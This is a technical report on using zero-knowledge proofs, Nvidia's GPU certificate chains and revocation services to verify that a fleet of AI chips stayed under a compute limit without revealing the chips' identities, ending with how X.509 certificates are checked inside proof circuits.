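# Zero-knowledge proofs that an AI chip's signing key is genuine and unrevoked

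## What has to be proved about each chip's key

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. More computing tends to produce more capable models, so lawmakers have started to write rules based on the amount of computing used. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own reports of how much computing they use.

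Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips and has agreed, with a regulator or with a rival state under a treaty, to keep their combined computing below a limit in every quarter. Each chip counts the FLOP it performs and, at the end of the quarter, signs a usage report stating the count. The company refuses to hand over the reports for the other side to add up, because they would show which chips it owns and how much it used each one. It instead offers a threshold proof, a short piece of data which shows that the reports exist, are genuine, and have counts that sum to less than the limit.

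Proving that each key is genuine is harder than proving the sum, because anyone can generate a signing key on a laptop and use it to sign a count of zero. The proof has to show that the manufacturer certified each of the 20,000 keys as belonging to a real chip and has not since revoked the certificate, without revealing the keys to the other side.

### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature without the private key. A chip's attestation key is the private key it uses to sign statements about itself.

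A public key alone carries no information about its owner. A certificate supplies that information. It is a small file, signed by another party, that contains a public key, a serial number and an expiry date. Manufacturers link certificates in a chain. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs the next certificate, and the last certificate covers the attestation key inside the chip. A verifier who already trusts the root key can check each certificate in turn and so come to trust a chip they have not encountered before. Nvidia's GPUs use a chain of five certificates, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of those chips.

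Certificates stay valid for years, and if a key leaks in that time, the issuer revokes its certificate. The issuer can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Or it can run a server that answers queries about single certificates under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), as NVIDIA does. A list or answer issued before a revocation won't show it, so both methods need some guard against stale data. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents one such guard, a random number in the query that the signed answer must repeat.

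### Zero-knowledge proofs and the tools around them

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows secret values satisfying a stated relation, without revealing anything else about them. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of what such proofs cost, a valid proof certifies that the encoded relation holds, under the security assumptions of the proof system, and hides the inputs designated as private. The proof covers only what is encoded, so if the designer forgets to encode a check, a proof can be valid without that check being made.

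The relation is usually written as a circuit, a fixed set of equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime. The prover and the verifier both see the circuit's public inputs, but only the prover knows the private ones. Rewriting a signature check as such equations is slow and error-prone. A zkVM avoids this work by proving that an ordinary program ran correctly, but it generally requires more computation.

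Proofs often need to refer to a long list without containing it, and the standard tool for this is a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The builder of the tree hashes every item on the list, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value is left, called the Merkle root. To show that an item is on the list, a prover supplies the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up to the root, which comes to 20 hashes for a million items. For revocation, the prover must instead show that a serial number is absent from a list. Sorted Merkle trees and a related tool, the accumulator, make such non-membership proofs possible. The data that a prover feeds into a non-membership proof is called its witness.

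A uniqueness tag, which cryptographers usually call a "nullifier", reveals when an owner has entered the same chip twice. The tag is computed from the chip's identity and the period, so a chip entered twice in one quarter has the same tag both times. Next quarter the chip has a new tag that nobody can link to the old one. The identity used in the tag has to include a secret. If the tag were just a hash of the serial number and the date, anyone with a sales ledger could hash every serial number in it and look for matches. The secret also has to be fixed for each chip, for example by a hash of it in the certificate. Otherwise the owner could pick a new secret to get a second tag for the same chip.

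### The full statement

For a fleet of *n* chips, numbered *i* = 1 to *n*, the proof has these inputs:

| Symbol | Value | Known to |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | the manufacturer's root public key | both sides |
| *D* | a digest of the revocation list, with its date | both sides |
| *T* | the period | both sides |
| *n* | the number of chips | both sides |
| *L* | the limit, in FLOP | both sides |
| *t*₁ … *t*ₙ | the uniqueness tags | both sides |
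| *C*ᵢ | the certificate chain of chip *i* | prover only |
| (*T*, *c*ᵢ), *σ*ᵢ | the usage report of chip *i*, with counter *c*ᵢ, and its signature | prover only |
| *w*ᵢ | the non-membership witness for chip *i* | prover only |
| *u*ᵢ | the secret behind the tag of chip *i* | prover only |

The prover has to know private inputs that meet all of the following conditions.

1. Every chain verifies. Starting from *R*, each signature in *C*ᵢ checks out under the key one step above it, no certificate has expired, and the last certificate contains an attestation key *k*ᵢ. Drop this, and the owner invents 20,000 keys and signs whatever it likes.
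2. Every report verifies under its certified key: Verify(*k*ᵢ, (*T*, *c*ᵢ), *σ*ᵢ) = true. Drop this, and the owner attaches made-up counts to genuine certificates.
3. No certificate is on the revocation list. For each serial number in *C*ᵢ, the witness *w*ᵢ shows its absence from the list behind *D*. Drop this, and a key that a thief extracted years ago, and that the manufacturer has long since disowned, still passes.
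4. Every tag is correct and all tags differ: *t*ᵢ = *F*(*u*ᵢ, *T*) for an agreed function *F*, and *t*ᵢ ≠ *t*ⱼ whenever *i* ≠ *j*. Drop this, and the owner enters the report of one idle chip 20,000 times.
5. The counters stay under the limit: *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ < *L*. Drop this, and the proof shows that the owner has some genuine chips, with no bearing on how much they computed.

The verifier can do some of these checks outside the circuit. The tags are public, so it can look for repeats itself, and it can also check that *D* is recent and comes from the issuer. Circuit arithmetic wraps around at the prime, so a total larger than the prime would come out too small. A 96-bit counter can hold about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a million such counters sum to less than 2¹¹⁶. Many proof systems use primes of around 254 bits, so in those systems the total cannot wrap as long as the circuit checks that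 each counter fits in 96 bits.

The proof has to rule out double counting because the verifier compares *n* with what it knows from elsewhere about the size of the fleet. Counting a chip twice adds to the total, but the owner can use a second copy of an idle chip's report to replace a busy chip's report without changing *n*. If the verifier has no outside knowledge of the fleet, the owner doesn't need this trick. It can leave out the busy chips, declare a smaller *n*, and still meet every condition on the list.

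Cryptography cannot close that gap. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore split verification into two tasks. The first is to check the uses of computing that a party has declared, and the second is to establish that there are no undeclared ones, including hidden data centres. For the second task, they propose relying partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. A threshold proof can help only with the first task.

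The statement is also large. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put frontier training clusters at more than 100,000 H100s. If each chain has five certificates and the verifier already trusts the root, each chip needs four signature checks for the chain and one for its report, so 100,000 chips need half a million. Many chips share their upper certificates, and a sensible circuit would check each shared certificate only once.

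### Why the owner hides its chips

The simple alternative is to disclose everything. The verifier then needs no proof circuit, and checking is fast. *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, a 2026 paper on auditing the bills of AI services, measured about 0.3 milliseconds to verify one signed receipt. At that speed, half a million checks take two and a half minutes. The verifier could also compare serial numbers with export records and notice a chip that should be in another country, which is impossible if the proof hides the chips' identities.

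Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that certain data centres approved under American export rules must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Serial numbers alone are weak evidence, however, and a signed report would be much harder to fake. The paper also describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. According to the charges, the conspirators put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already gone to China.

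A domestic regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality may reasonably prefer disclosure. The case for hiding information is strongest when the verifier is a rival or the proof is public. In those cases, disclosure could expose three kinds of information.

Fleet size is the one detail that companies visibly guard. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has to infer it in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity only as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI is also unsure whether these figures include the computing that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. The threshold proof is an awkward compromise here because *n*, the total number of chips, is a public input that the verifier sees. If *n* were hidden, the verifier could not notice that chips were missing.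 The proof still hides finer details, such as how many chips sit at each site and which of them stood idle.

A chip's certificates can reveal its location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), a study of attestation on Intel cloud servers, points out that the certificate chain of a virtual machine's security module often encodes the cloud region and availability zone, and that each processor has a unique identifier. A GPU's chain need not contain a region, but its serial number and a shipping record together reveal its location. Two quarters of disclosed reports would show chips moving between sites. With the counters as well, an observer could probably tell which building had started a large training run.

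Disclosing the chains would also reveal a company's mix of suppliers, because each chain ends at some manufacturer's root key. Outsiders currently know this mix only roughly, and Epoch AI has less information on who buys AMD's chips than on who buys Nvidia's. Both competitors and attackers would like to know it. The newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, observes that Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, each with its own security design, and that model weights are only as safe as the weakest of them. The statement above also reveals the mix if a company has to give a separate proof for each root key. To prevent this, *R* can be a list of accepted root keys, and the circuit can show that each chain ends at one of them without revealing which.

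### The nearest proposal: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design closest to a threshold proof in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that the British research funder ARIA commissioned. They want to put every AI chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, auditable chip called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and signs claims about what the AI chip has done. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the private key used to sign the claims.

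The claims are receipts, and guarantee processors can combine them. Suppose devices A, B and C contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP to a result. A guarantee processor checks the three receipts and issues a new one for *X* + *Y* + *Z*, then replaces the exact total with "less than *L*". The verifier sees only the last receipt. For a trained model, the claim is that training used less than *L* total FLOP.

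Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how guarantee processors could count FLOP across a cluster. When a chip powers up, its guarantee processor generates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor prepends its whole log, which lists every session whose work could have influenced the data and the FLOP count for each. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the rest.

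The chips keep a list of counts by session instead of a single running total to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. With running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A has 2,000 for its own session and 1,000 for B's, which add up to the correct 3,000. Each entry takes 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sessions takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange.

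A developer could try to get around a cap on FLOP per training run by taking the output of one run out of the cluster and bringing it back as "data" for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the system delay it. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

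This count measures something different from the one in the threshold proof. It traces the computing behind one model, while a fleet total covers everything the chips did in a period and needs no history of the data. To show that no model crossed a threshold, Petrie and colleagues also rely on fleet-wide totals. The owner accounts for every workload, and the workloads have to add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

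The designs also differ in what the verifier has to trust. Petrie and Aarne loosely describe their automated checks as "a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof". The guarantee processor reads the details and signs a summary, and the verifier relies on that signature. An attacker with the key of one aggregating processor could sign any total. In a threshold proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust the computer that calculates the sum, because that computer cannot produce a valid proof of a false sum, and an attacker with a stolen chip key can falsify only that chip's counter. That seems a good reason to want the cryptographic version, even though the hardware version would need less computation and could enforce many more kinds of rule.

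Petrie and Aarne mention telling real devices from fakes with a lookup table of public keys, which the manufacturer would typically supply. Under a treaty, each party that monitors the factory could publish its own table, and third parties could compare them. Such a table is a key registry, and a proof that a key is in the registry could replace the certificate chain in the statement above.

### What exists so far

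Nobody has built the complete proof for AI accelerators. The least developed part is the usage report. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. The H100 has FLOP counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Signing a counter's reading would show which chip it came from, but not whether it was correct.

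Other parts exist separately, on other hardware or for other purposes. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, presents code that checks the certificate chain of an Intel server's attestation inside a zkVM. Rezabek and colleagues suggest hiding such a chain behind a Merkle membership proof but did not build this. The token-billing system in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* produces signed receipts and zero-knowledge proofs of the charges, and proving takes about 113 milliseconds per call. Its circuit checks the arithmetic and some commitments, but the host computer checks the link to the receipts outside the proof.

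In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya declines to rely on hardware signing keys as the only defence against tampering. Cankaya also considers total FLOP too coarse a measure to catch covert development, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that a handful of vendors own the silicon, and that new verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They propose proving steps of the training computation itself, and estimate a working proof of concept in about 36 months, at 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of training. Their strongest version relies on physical taps that an auditor installs on the network. The version they think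 could be deployed sooner uses network cards that attest to their own firmware and identity, so the verifier again needs to know whether a device's key is genuine and unrevoked. Of the private inputs in the table, only the certificate chain already ships with accelerators.

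## Nvidia's certificate chain and revocation service

Nvidia built its certificate chain for confidential computing, a mode in which a GPU encrypts its traffic so that the cloud company running the server cannot read a customer's data. Before sending any data to the GPU, the customer's software requests an attestation report, a signed description of the chip's firmware and settings. The certificate chain shows that the key that signed the report is in a real Nvidia GPU. The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, is the best-documented model.

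### From the root to the attestation key

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* traced the H100's five levels.

| Level | Where the private key is | What it signs | Chips that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia | its own certificate and those of models | all GPUs under this root |
| Model | Nvidia | provisioner certificates | probably all GPUs of one model |
| Provisioner | Nvidia, probably at a factory | device identity certificates | one factory or batch; size unpublished |
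| Device identity | fuses in the chip | the attestation certificate | one |
| Attestation | the chip, which derives it at each full reset | attestation reports | one |

The lowest two certificates come from the GPU and the other three from its driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. In a threshold proof, the public input *R* provides the same protection.

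Nvidia publishes little about who keeps the upper keys for GPUs, but more about those for the switch trays that connect GPUs within a rack. For the trays, Nvidia says an internal company service manages the root key, headquarters stores the second-level key, and the manufacturing facilities have multiple third-level keys, which certify the devices. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, a download page for a newer switch tray, lists four such issuing certificates, numbered between 01 and 17. If GPUs follow the same pattern, a provisioner certificate could reveal which factory a chip came from, so the circuit should keep that certificate private too.

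The identity key ties the certificate chain to a physical chip. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key, and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. That wording implies that copies exist outside the chip for a while. Anyone who kept one could sign as that chip, and a threshold proof would accept the signatures.

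The attestation key is less permanent than the identity key. At each full reset, the GPU computes it from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware, and the identity key then signs a certificate for it. The same inputs always give the same key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Blueprint* study, mentions only measurements of the security fuses in describing how the key is derived. The later account fits better with Nvidia's verifier, which checks that a firmware ID in the certificate matches the report.

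If the later account is right, a firmware update gives a chip a new attestation key that Nvidia takes no part in certifying. A uniqueness tag computed from the attestation key would not catch duplicates, because the owner could update a chip's firmware mid-quarter and enter the chip twice. The tag has to depend on the identity level, which never changes.

Nvidia's design provides no obvious secret from which to compute the tag. The private identity key stays in the fuses, so the owner cannot use it as an input to a proof. Nvidia keeps a copy of the public key, so that key is not secret from Nvidia. The simplest fix is probably to have the chip compute the tag from a fused secret and include the tag in the signed usage report, since usage reports need new firmware anyway.

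### Keys that certify firmware

The certificate chain of BlueField-3, a network processor that Nvidia sells for the same data centres, shows more clearly how a device key can certify further keys. The chain has six levels, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The first three certificates come with the device's software image. The factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. The device creates the last two every time it boots and keeps them in volatile memory, so they are lost when the power goes off.

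The fifth certificate contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable piece of firmware. The sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and its key signs the device's reports. This layered design is called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each stage of the boot hashes the next stage before running it, derives a new key from its own secret and that hash, and certifies the new key. It then passes on the new key and withholds its own secret. Tampered firmware has a different hash, so it receives a different key and a certificate that contains the wrong hash.

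A threshold proof adds up counters, which are only reliable if the firmware that maintains them is trustworthy. The circuit could check the firmware by comparing the hash in the certificate with an approved list. For the H100's shorter chain, it could use the firmware ID in the attestation certificate.

BlueField-3 also has extra slots for customers' own certificate chains. In principle, an inspector could use such a slot to certify a device's key on site, and the proof could then rely on a treaty body's root key instead of the manufacturer's. Nvidia's GPU documents do not describe equivalent slots.

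### How Blackwell differs

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list confidential computing on the Blackwell B200 as generally available, with one GPU per virtual machine.

The known differences between Hopper and Blackwell are in how the chip starts up. On Hopper, a small on-chip processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks and launches the firmware of the GPU's control processor. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this as a single message exchange that does not involve SEC2, another security processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that SEC2 can also launch the firmware on Blackwell.

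A verifier outside the chip would not notice the change if the certificates kept their format, and some evidence suggests they did. For the switch system in Blackwell racks, NVIDIA specifies SHA-384 hashes and ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve, as in its Hopper certificates. But no public account describes each level of a Blackwell GPU's certificate chain, as the IBM and Ohio State researchers did for the H100.

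It is unclear even on Hopper which processor signs the report. Nvidia's patents suggest it is SEC2, while a talk by Nvidia engineers suggests it is the FSP. The difference doesn't matter to customers, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it would matter to an engineer adding a compute counter, because the processor that signs would need a trustworthy way to get the count.

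### Requesting a report

The request has to guard against replay, because otherwise an owner could record one good report and present it for years. In the procedure Nertney describes, the verifier's software generates a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits, and sends it to the GPU through the driver. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs them together with its attestation key. The verifier then checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce.

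Nvidia also runs a remote service that does the checking for customers. It stores each nonce with a hash of the device's public key for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same pair. Because the rule applies per device, a whole fleet could use the same nonce. That suits a threshold proof, since the verifier could announce one random number at the end of the quarter and require every usage report to contain it. The number would reveal nothing about any individual chip because it would be the same for all of them.

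The certificates use X.509, the format that websites also use. A P-384 public key is a point *Q* on an elliptic curve, with two coordinates of 48 bytes each. A signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). To check it, the verifier hashes the message with SHA-384 to get a number *e*, and computes

*P* = (*e*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q*,

where *G* is a fixed point on the curve and the divisions are modulo *m*, the order of *G*. The signature is valid if the first coordinate of *P* equals *r* modulo *m*. Multiplying a point by a 384-bit number takes several hundred additions on the curve, which an ordinary processor does in well under a millisecond but which is expensive inside a proof.

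### What the reports contain

An H100 report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads the expected hashes for those versions from Nvidia, in signed files called reference integrity manifests, and compares them with those in the report.

Nvidia lists 31 claims that its current verifier can return about a GPU, including the hardware model, the results of the certificate checks and whether debugging is enabled, but none covers how much work the chip has done. Nertney adds that the H100 disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is running. A developer mode turns them back on. A single quarterly total of the chip's work would reveal much less than these fine-grained counters, so Nvidia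 could probably offer one and still keep customers' workloads confidential.

The message format seems to have room for a counter. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body, decodes the reference values for Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network card. Four of the card's five measurements are hashes, and the fifth is a plain four-byte value. If GPU reports also allow plain values, an existing record could hold the counter. The hard part would be writing firmware that maintains the count and prevents the owner from resetting it.

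### The revocation service

Nvidia's OCSP service reports the current status of device identity certificates. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, a query identifies a certificate by its serial number and by hashes of its issuer's name and key. It can also include a nonce. The signed response repeats those identifiers and adds the certificate's status, the time of the response and how long it is valid.

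The sample answer in the documentation, which Nvidia's server produced on 11 September 2024, expired exactly 24 hours later. It covers a certificate from the branch that signs firmware reference values, so answers about GPUs may last for a different time. The sample query also omits the nonce, so anyone could reuse the answer until it expired.

A separate key signs the status answers, again with ECDSA on P-384 and SHA-384. In the sample, the authority that issued the certificate being checked also issued the certificate for this responder key. The responder's certificate was valid for three years and permitted the key to sign only status answers. It was also marked as exempt from revocation checks, because checking it would require another signed answer, and so on.

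OCSP reports a certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Under the standard, "good" means only that the issuer has not revoked a certificate with that serial number. It does not prove that the issuer ever issued one, so a circuit that checks the status must still check the certificate chain. Nvidia's verifier combines this status with its own checks and reports each chain as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, with the reason for any revocation.

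One revocation reason, CERT_HOLD, has its own warning. In X.509, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift later. The parties to a compute limit would have to agree in advance how to treat a chip on hold, because it can keep computing while its certificate fails the check.

### Why a private proof needs something else

OCSP does not provide the revocation list needed to compute the digest *D*. No one can rebuild the list by querying every possible serial number, because the serial number in the sample has 64 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values.

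The owner can query Nvidia's revocation service and use the signed answers as private inputs to the proof. If the verifier sent the queries, the owner would have to give it the serial numbers, which the proof is meant to hide. The circuit would check that each answer is genuine, has the status "good" and covers an agreed date. Collecting answers for 20,000 chips within a day would take one query every 4.3 seconds, which is easy.

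This would work, but the information would leak to Nvidia instead. The company would see one customer query every chip in the fleet just before the deadline. If the verifier also demands fresh answers and announces one nonce for the whole fleet, Nvidia can search its logs for that nonce and identify exactly which chips the proof covers.

Checking the reports locally doesn't solve this, because the local software still calls Nvidia's OCSP server, according to the company's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. For isolated sites, Nvidia sells access to Trust Outpost, which, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*, stores status answers on the customer's premises. Such a store can keep Nvidia from seeing when the owner checks a chip, but it still has to get a signed answer about each certificate from Nvidia at some point.

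OCSP also requires the parties to trust Nvidia, because each answer goes only to whoever asked for it. If Nvidia published a list instead, everyone could compare copies, and it would risk exposure by giving different lists to different people. Under a treaty between rival states, Nvidia would be subject to the law of one of them. It could mark the other state's working chips as revoked, or a friendly company's stolen keys as good, without the other side seeing a discrepancy.

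Nvidia publishes revocation lists for some certificates. The IETF page includes a certificate for the key that signs the ConnectX-7's reference values. The certificate is valid for 15 years and gives the addresses of a revocation list and the OCSP service. Nvidia therefore already has the means to publish lists, and a similar list for each GPU provisioner would supply the missing *D*. There appears to be no public list for GPU certificates. Nertney mentions comparing a GPU's certificate with a revocation list, but names OCSP as the way to get the list.

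There also appears to be no public report of Nvidia revoking a GPU's identity certificate, even after attacks in 2025 that affected GPU attestation. This is weak evidence that Nvidia has never revoked one, because people can learn of a revocation from the OCSP service only if they already have the certificate's serial number.

### What a circuit must check for one GPU

The count below covers a GPU with Nvidia's present certificates and OCSP responses, plus a usage report signed by the GPU's attestation key. It assumes that the verifier trusts the root and that there are three OCSP responses, one each for the model, provisioner and device identity certificates. It assumes no response for the attestation certificate, because the chip itself issues that certificate and Nvidia presumably has no record of it. Each response comes with a responder's certificate, as in Nvidia's sample.

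| Item | For each chip | Shared by chips from one provisioner |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on certificates in the chain | 2 | 2 |
| Signatures on usage reports | 1 | 0 |
| Signatures on status answers | 1 | 2 |
| Signatures on responders' certificates | 0 | 3 |
| Total ECDSA signatures | 4 | 7 |
| SHA-384 hashes of signed data | 4 | 7 |
| SHA-1 hashes identifying issuers | 0 | 6 |
| Parsed fields | 17 | 34 |

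The 17 fields for each chip seem to be the minimum needed. The identity certificate supplies five: its serial number, start date, expiry date, public key and permission to sign other certificates. The attestation certificate supplies four: two dates, a public key and the firmware ID. The status answer supplies two issuer hashes, a serial number, a status and two dates, and the usage report supplies a period and a count. The circuit must check that the serial number in the status answer matches the one in the identity certificate, that the status is "good", and that the firmware ID is on the approved list.

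Parsing a certificate is fiddly because field lengths vary, so the public key can start at a different byte in each one. X.509 stores each field as a type, a length and the content. The circuit has to follow the lengths from the beginning of the certificate to be sure it has read the key and not other bytes.

The amount of hashing also depends on the format. SHA-384 processes data in 128-byte blocks. The signed part of the responder's certificate in Nvidia's sample is 513 bytes and takes five blocks. If an H100 report uses SHA-384 for its 64 records, the hashes alone fill 24 blocks. A usage report with only a period, a 12-byte counter, a tag and a nonce could fit into one block, so it would make sense for the chip to sign it separately.

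The fleet of 20,000 chips needs 80,000 signature checks, plus seven shared ones and three more for each additional provisioner. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 400,000. A quarter of these checks are for the status answers.

The owner could shorten the work by letting Nvidia's remote service check each chip and sign the result. Intel's Trust Authority already uses the service this way, though without a zero-knowledge proof. It sends GPU evidence to Nvidia and copies the returned claims into its own signed token. If Nvidia added the counter to those claims, a circuit might need to verify only one signature per chip. Nvidia would then learn every chip's identity and count, and the other side would have to trust that Nvidia had done the checks.

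## Checking X.509 certificates inside a proof, from Cinderella to zk-X509

Cryptographers have been checking X.509 certificates inside zero-knowledge proofs since 2016, for websites, identity cards and phones. No one seems to have published a version for AI chips, but Nvidia's GPU certificates use the same format, so most of the methods apply to them.

### One certificate, step by step

To prove that the certificate for a GPU's identity key is valid, the owner feeds the whole file into the circuit as a private input, together with the issuer's public key. The circuit then has to:

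1. find the fields it needs among the bytes;
2. hash the signed part, which is everything before the signature and the name of its algorithm;
3. check the signature on that hash under the issuer's public key;
4. check that the date of the proof falls between the certificate's start and expiry dates;
5. check that the certificate permits what its key is doing in the chain. The GPU's identity key signs another certificate, so it needs permission to issue certificates.

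The circuit repeats these steps for each certificate up to the root key *R*.

Step 5, which checks that a certificate's holder is allowed to issue other certificates, is easy to forget. *Cinderella* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2016) lists a decade of certificate failures and describes skipping this check as a recurring and catastrophic bug. Without it, anyone with an ordinary certificate can issue more of them. In a fleet proof, a thief with one chip's attestation key could certify any number of invented chips.

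### Reading the fields

An ordinary program parsing a certificate reads a length byte and jumps ahead by that many bytes. A circuit cannot jump, because its equations are fixed before anyone knows what the certificate contains. If the public key could start at any of 50 positions, the circuit needs equations for all 50.

Parsing mistakes can make the proof insecure. Certificates contain text that the applicant chose, such as a name. If a prover can make the circuit start reading at the wrong byte, the circuit could accept part of that text as a public key. The issuer's signature would still be valid because the file is unchanged.

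Cinderella was built to let people log in to websites, or vote in the online election system Helios, by proving that they hold a valid certificate instead of showing it. It avoids parsing the certificate inside the circuit. The designer first writes a template for one kind of certificate, marking which parts are constant and which vary. In one published template, the issuer's name is constant, the serial number is 10 to 20 bytes long and each date is 13 bytes. A compiler turns the template into C code, and a second compiler, Geppetto, turns that code into a circuit.

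The prover runs an ordinary program outside the circuit to parse the certificate and pass in the variable fields. The circuit puts these fields back between the constants, adds the length bytes and hashes the result. Nobody has to trust the parser, because if it supplied a wrong serial number, the rebuilt certificate would have a different hash and the issuer's signature would not match. The method depends on X.509's encoding rule that any given content can be written in only one way. Without this rule, the same bytes might have a second reading.

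Templates suit GPUs because a manufacturer issues many certificates in a few layouts. But each new layout needs a new template and a new circuit.

DeStefano, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a more efficient way to parse data inside the circuit. Their system, NOPE, proves that a website's key belongs to its domain name. It relies on DNSSEC, a chain of signatures that runs from the root of the internet's naming system down to each domain. Like X.509 certificates, DNSSEC records contain fields of varying length.

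NOPE measures the work of proving in constraints. Each constraint is an equation with one multiplication of unknown values. Additions and multiplications by known constants add no constraints. NOPE's parser scans the record for the start of the right field, using four constraints per byte, then cuts out a piece of fixed length and sets any surplus bytes at its end to zero.

The last of these operations shows where the savings come from. Suppose the field ends at position *ℓ* in a piece of *L* bytes. The obvious method compares every position with *ℓ*, which takes *L* × (2 + log₂ *L*) constraints, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,000 bytes that is 12,000. In NOPE, the prover instead supplies a number *z*ⱼ for each position *j*, and the circuit requires that

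(*j* − *ℓ*) · *z*ⱼ = 0.

Every *z*ⱼ must then be zero except the one at *ℓ*, and a further constraint that they sum to 1 makes that one equal to 1. Keeping a running sum from the far end gives a 1 at every position up to *ℓ* and a 0 at every position after it, and adds no constraints. The circuit then multiplies each byte by its 1 or 0, which brings the total to 2*L* + 1 constraints, or 2,001 for 1,000 bytes.

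### Checking a signature with the wrong arithmetic

Signature schemes rarely use the same modulus as the circuit, and theirs is often larger. The circuit therefore has to split each number into pieces, multiply the pieces and take the remainder modulo the signature's modulus, using only arithmetic modulo the circuit's prime.

This problem is smaller than one might expect for RSA, an older signature scheme that many certificates still use. To check an RSA signature *S* with the usual settings, the verifier calculates *S*⁶⁵⁵³⁷ modulo a number *N* of 2,048 bits or more. Because 65,537 is 2¹⁶ + 1, this takes 16 squarings and one more multiplication. Cinderella splits the numbers into 120-bit pieces, so that the product of two pieces still fits below the circuit's prime. To avoid division, it has the prover supply a quotient *Q* and a remainder *R*′ for each squaring, and the circuit only checks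 that *S*² = *Q* × *N* + *R*′.

An elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA) uses shorter numbers than an RSA signature but takes far more steps to check. On P-256, the 256-bit relative of the P-384 curve in Nvidia's certificates, DeStefano and colleagues count more than 500 point additions and doublings per signature. With the best earlier circuits, each of these took 12 to 23 multiplications modulo the curve's prime, so one signature needed at least 6,000 multiplications. An ECDSA check took about 17 times as much work as an RSA check.

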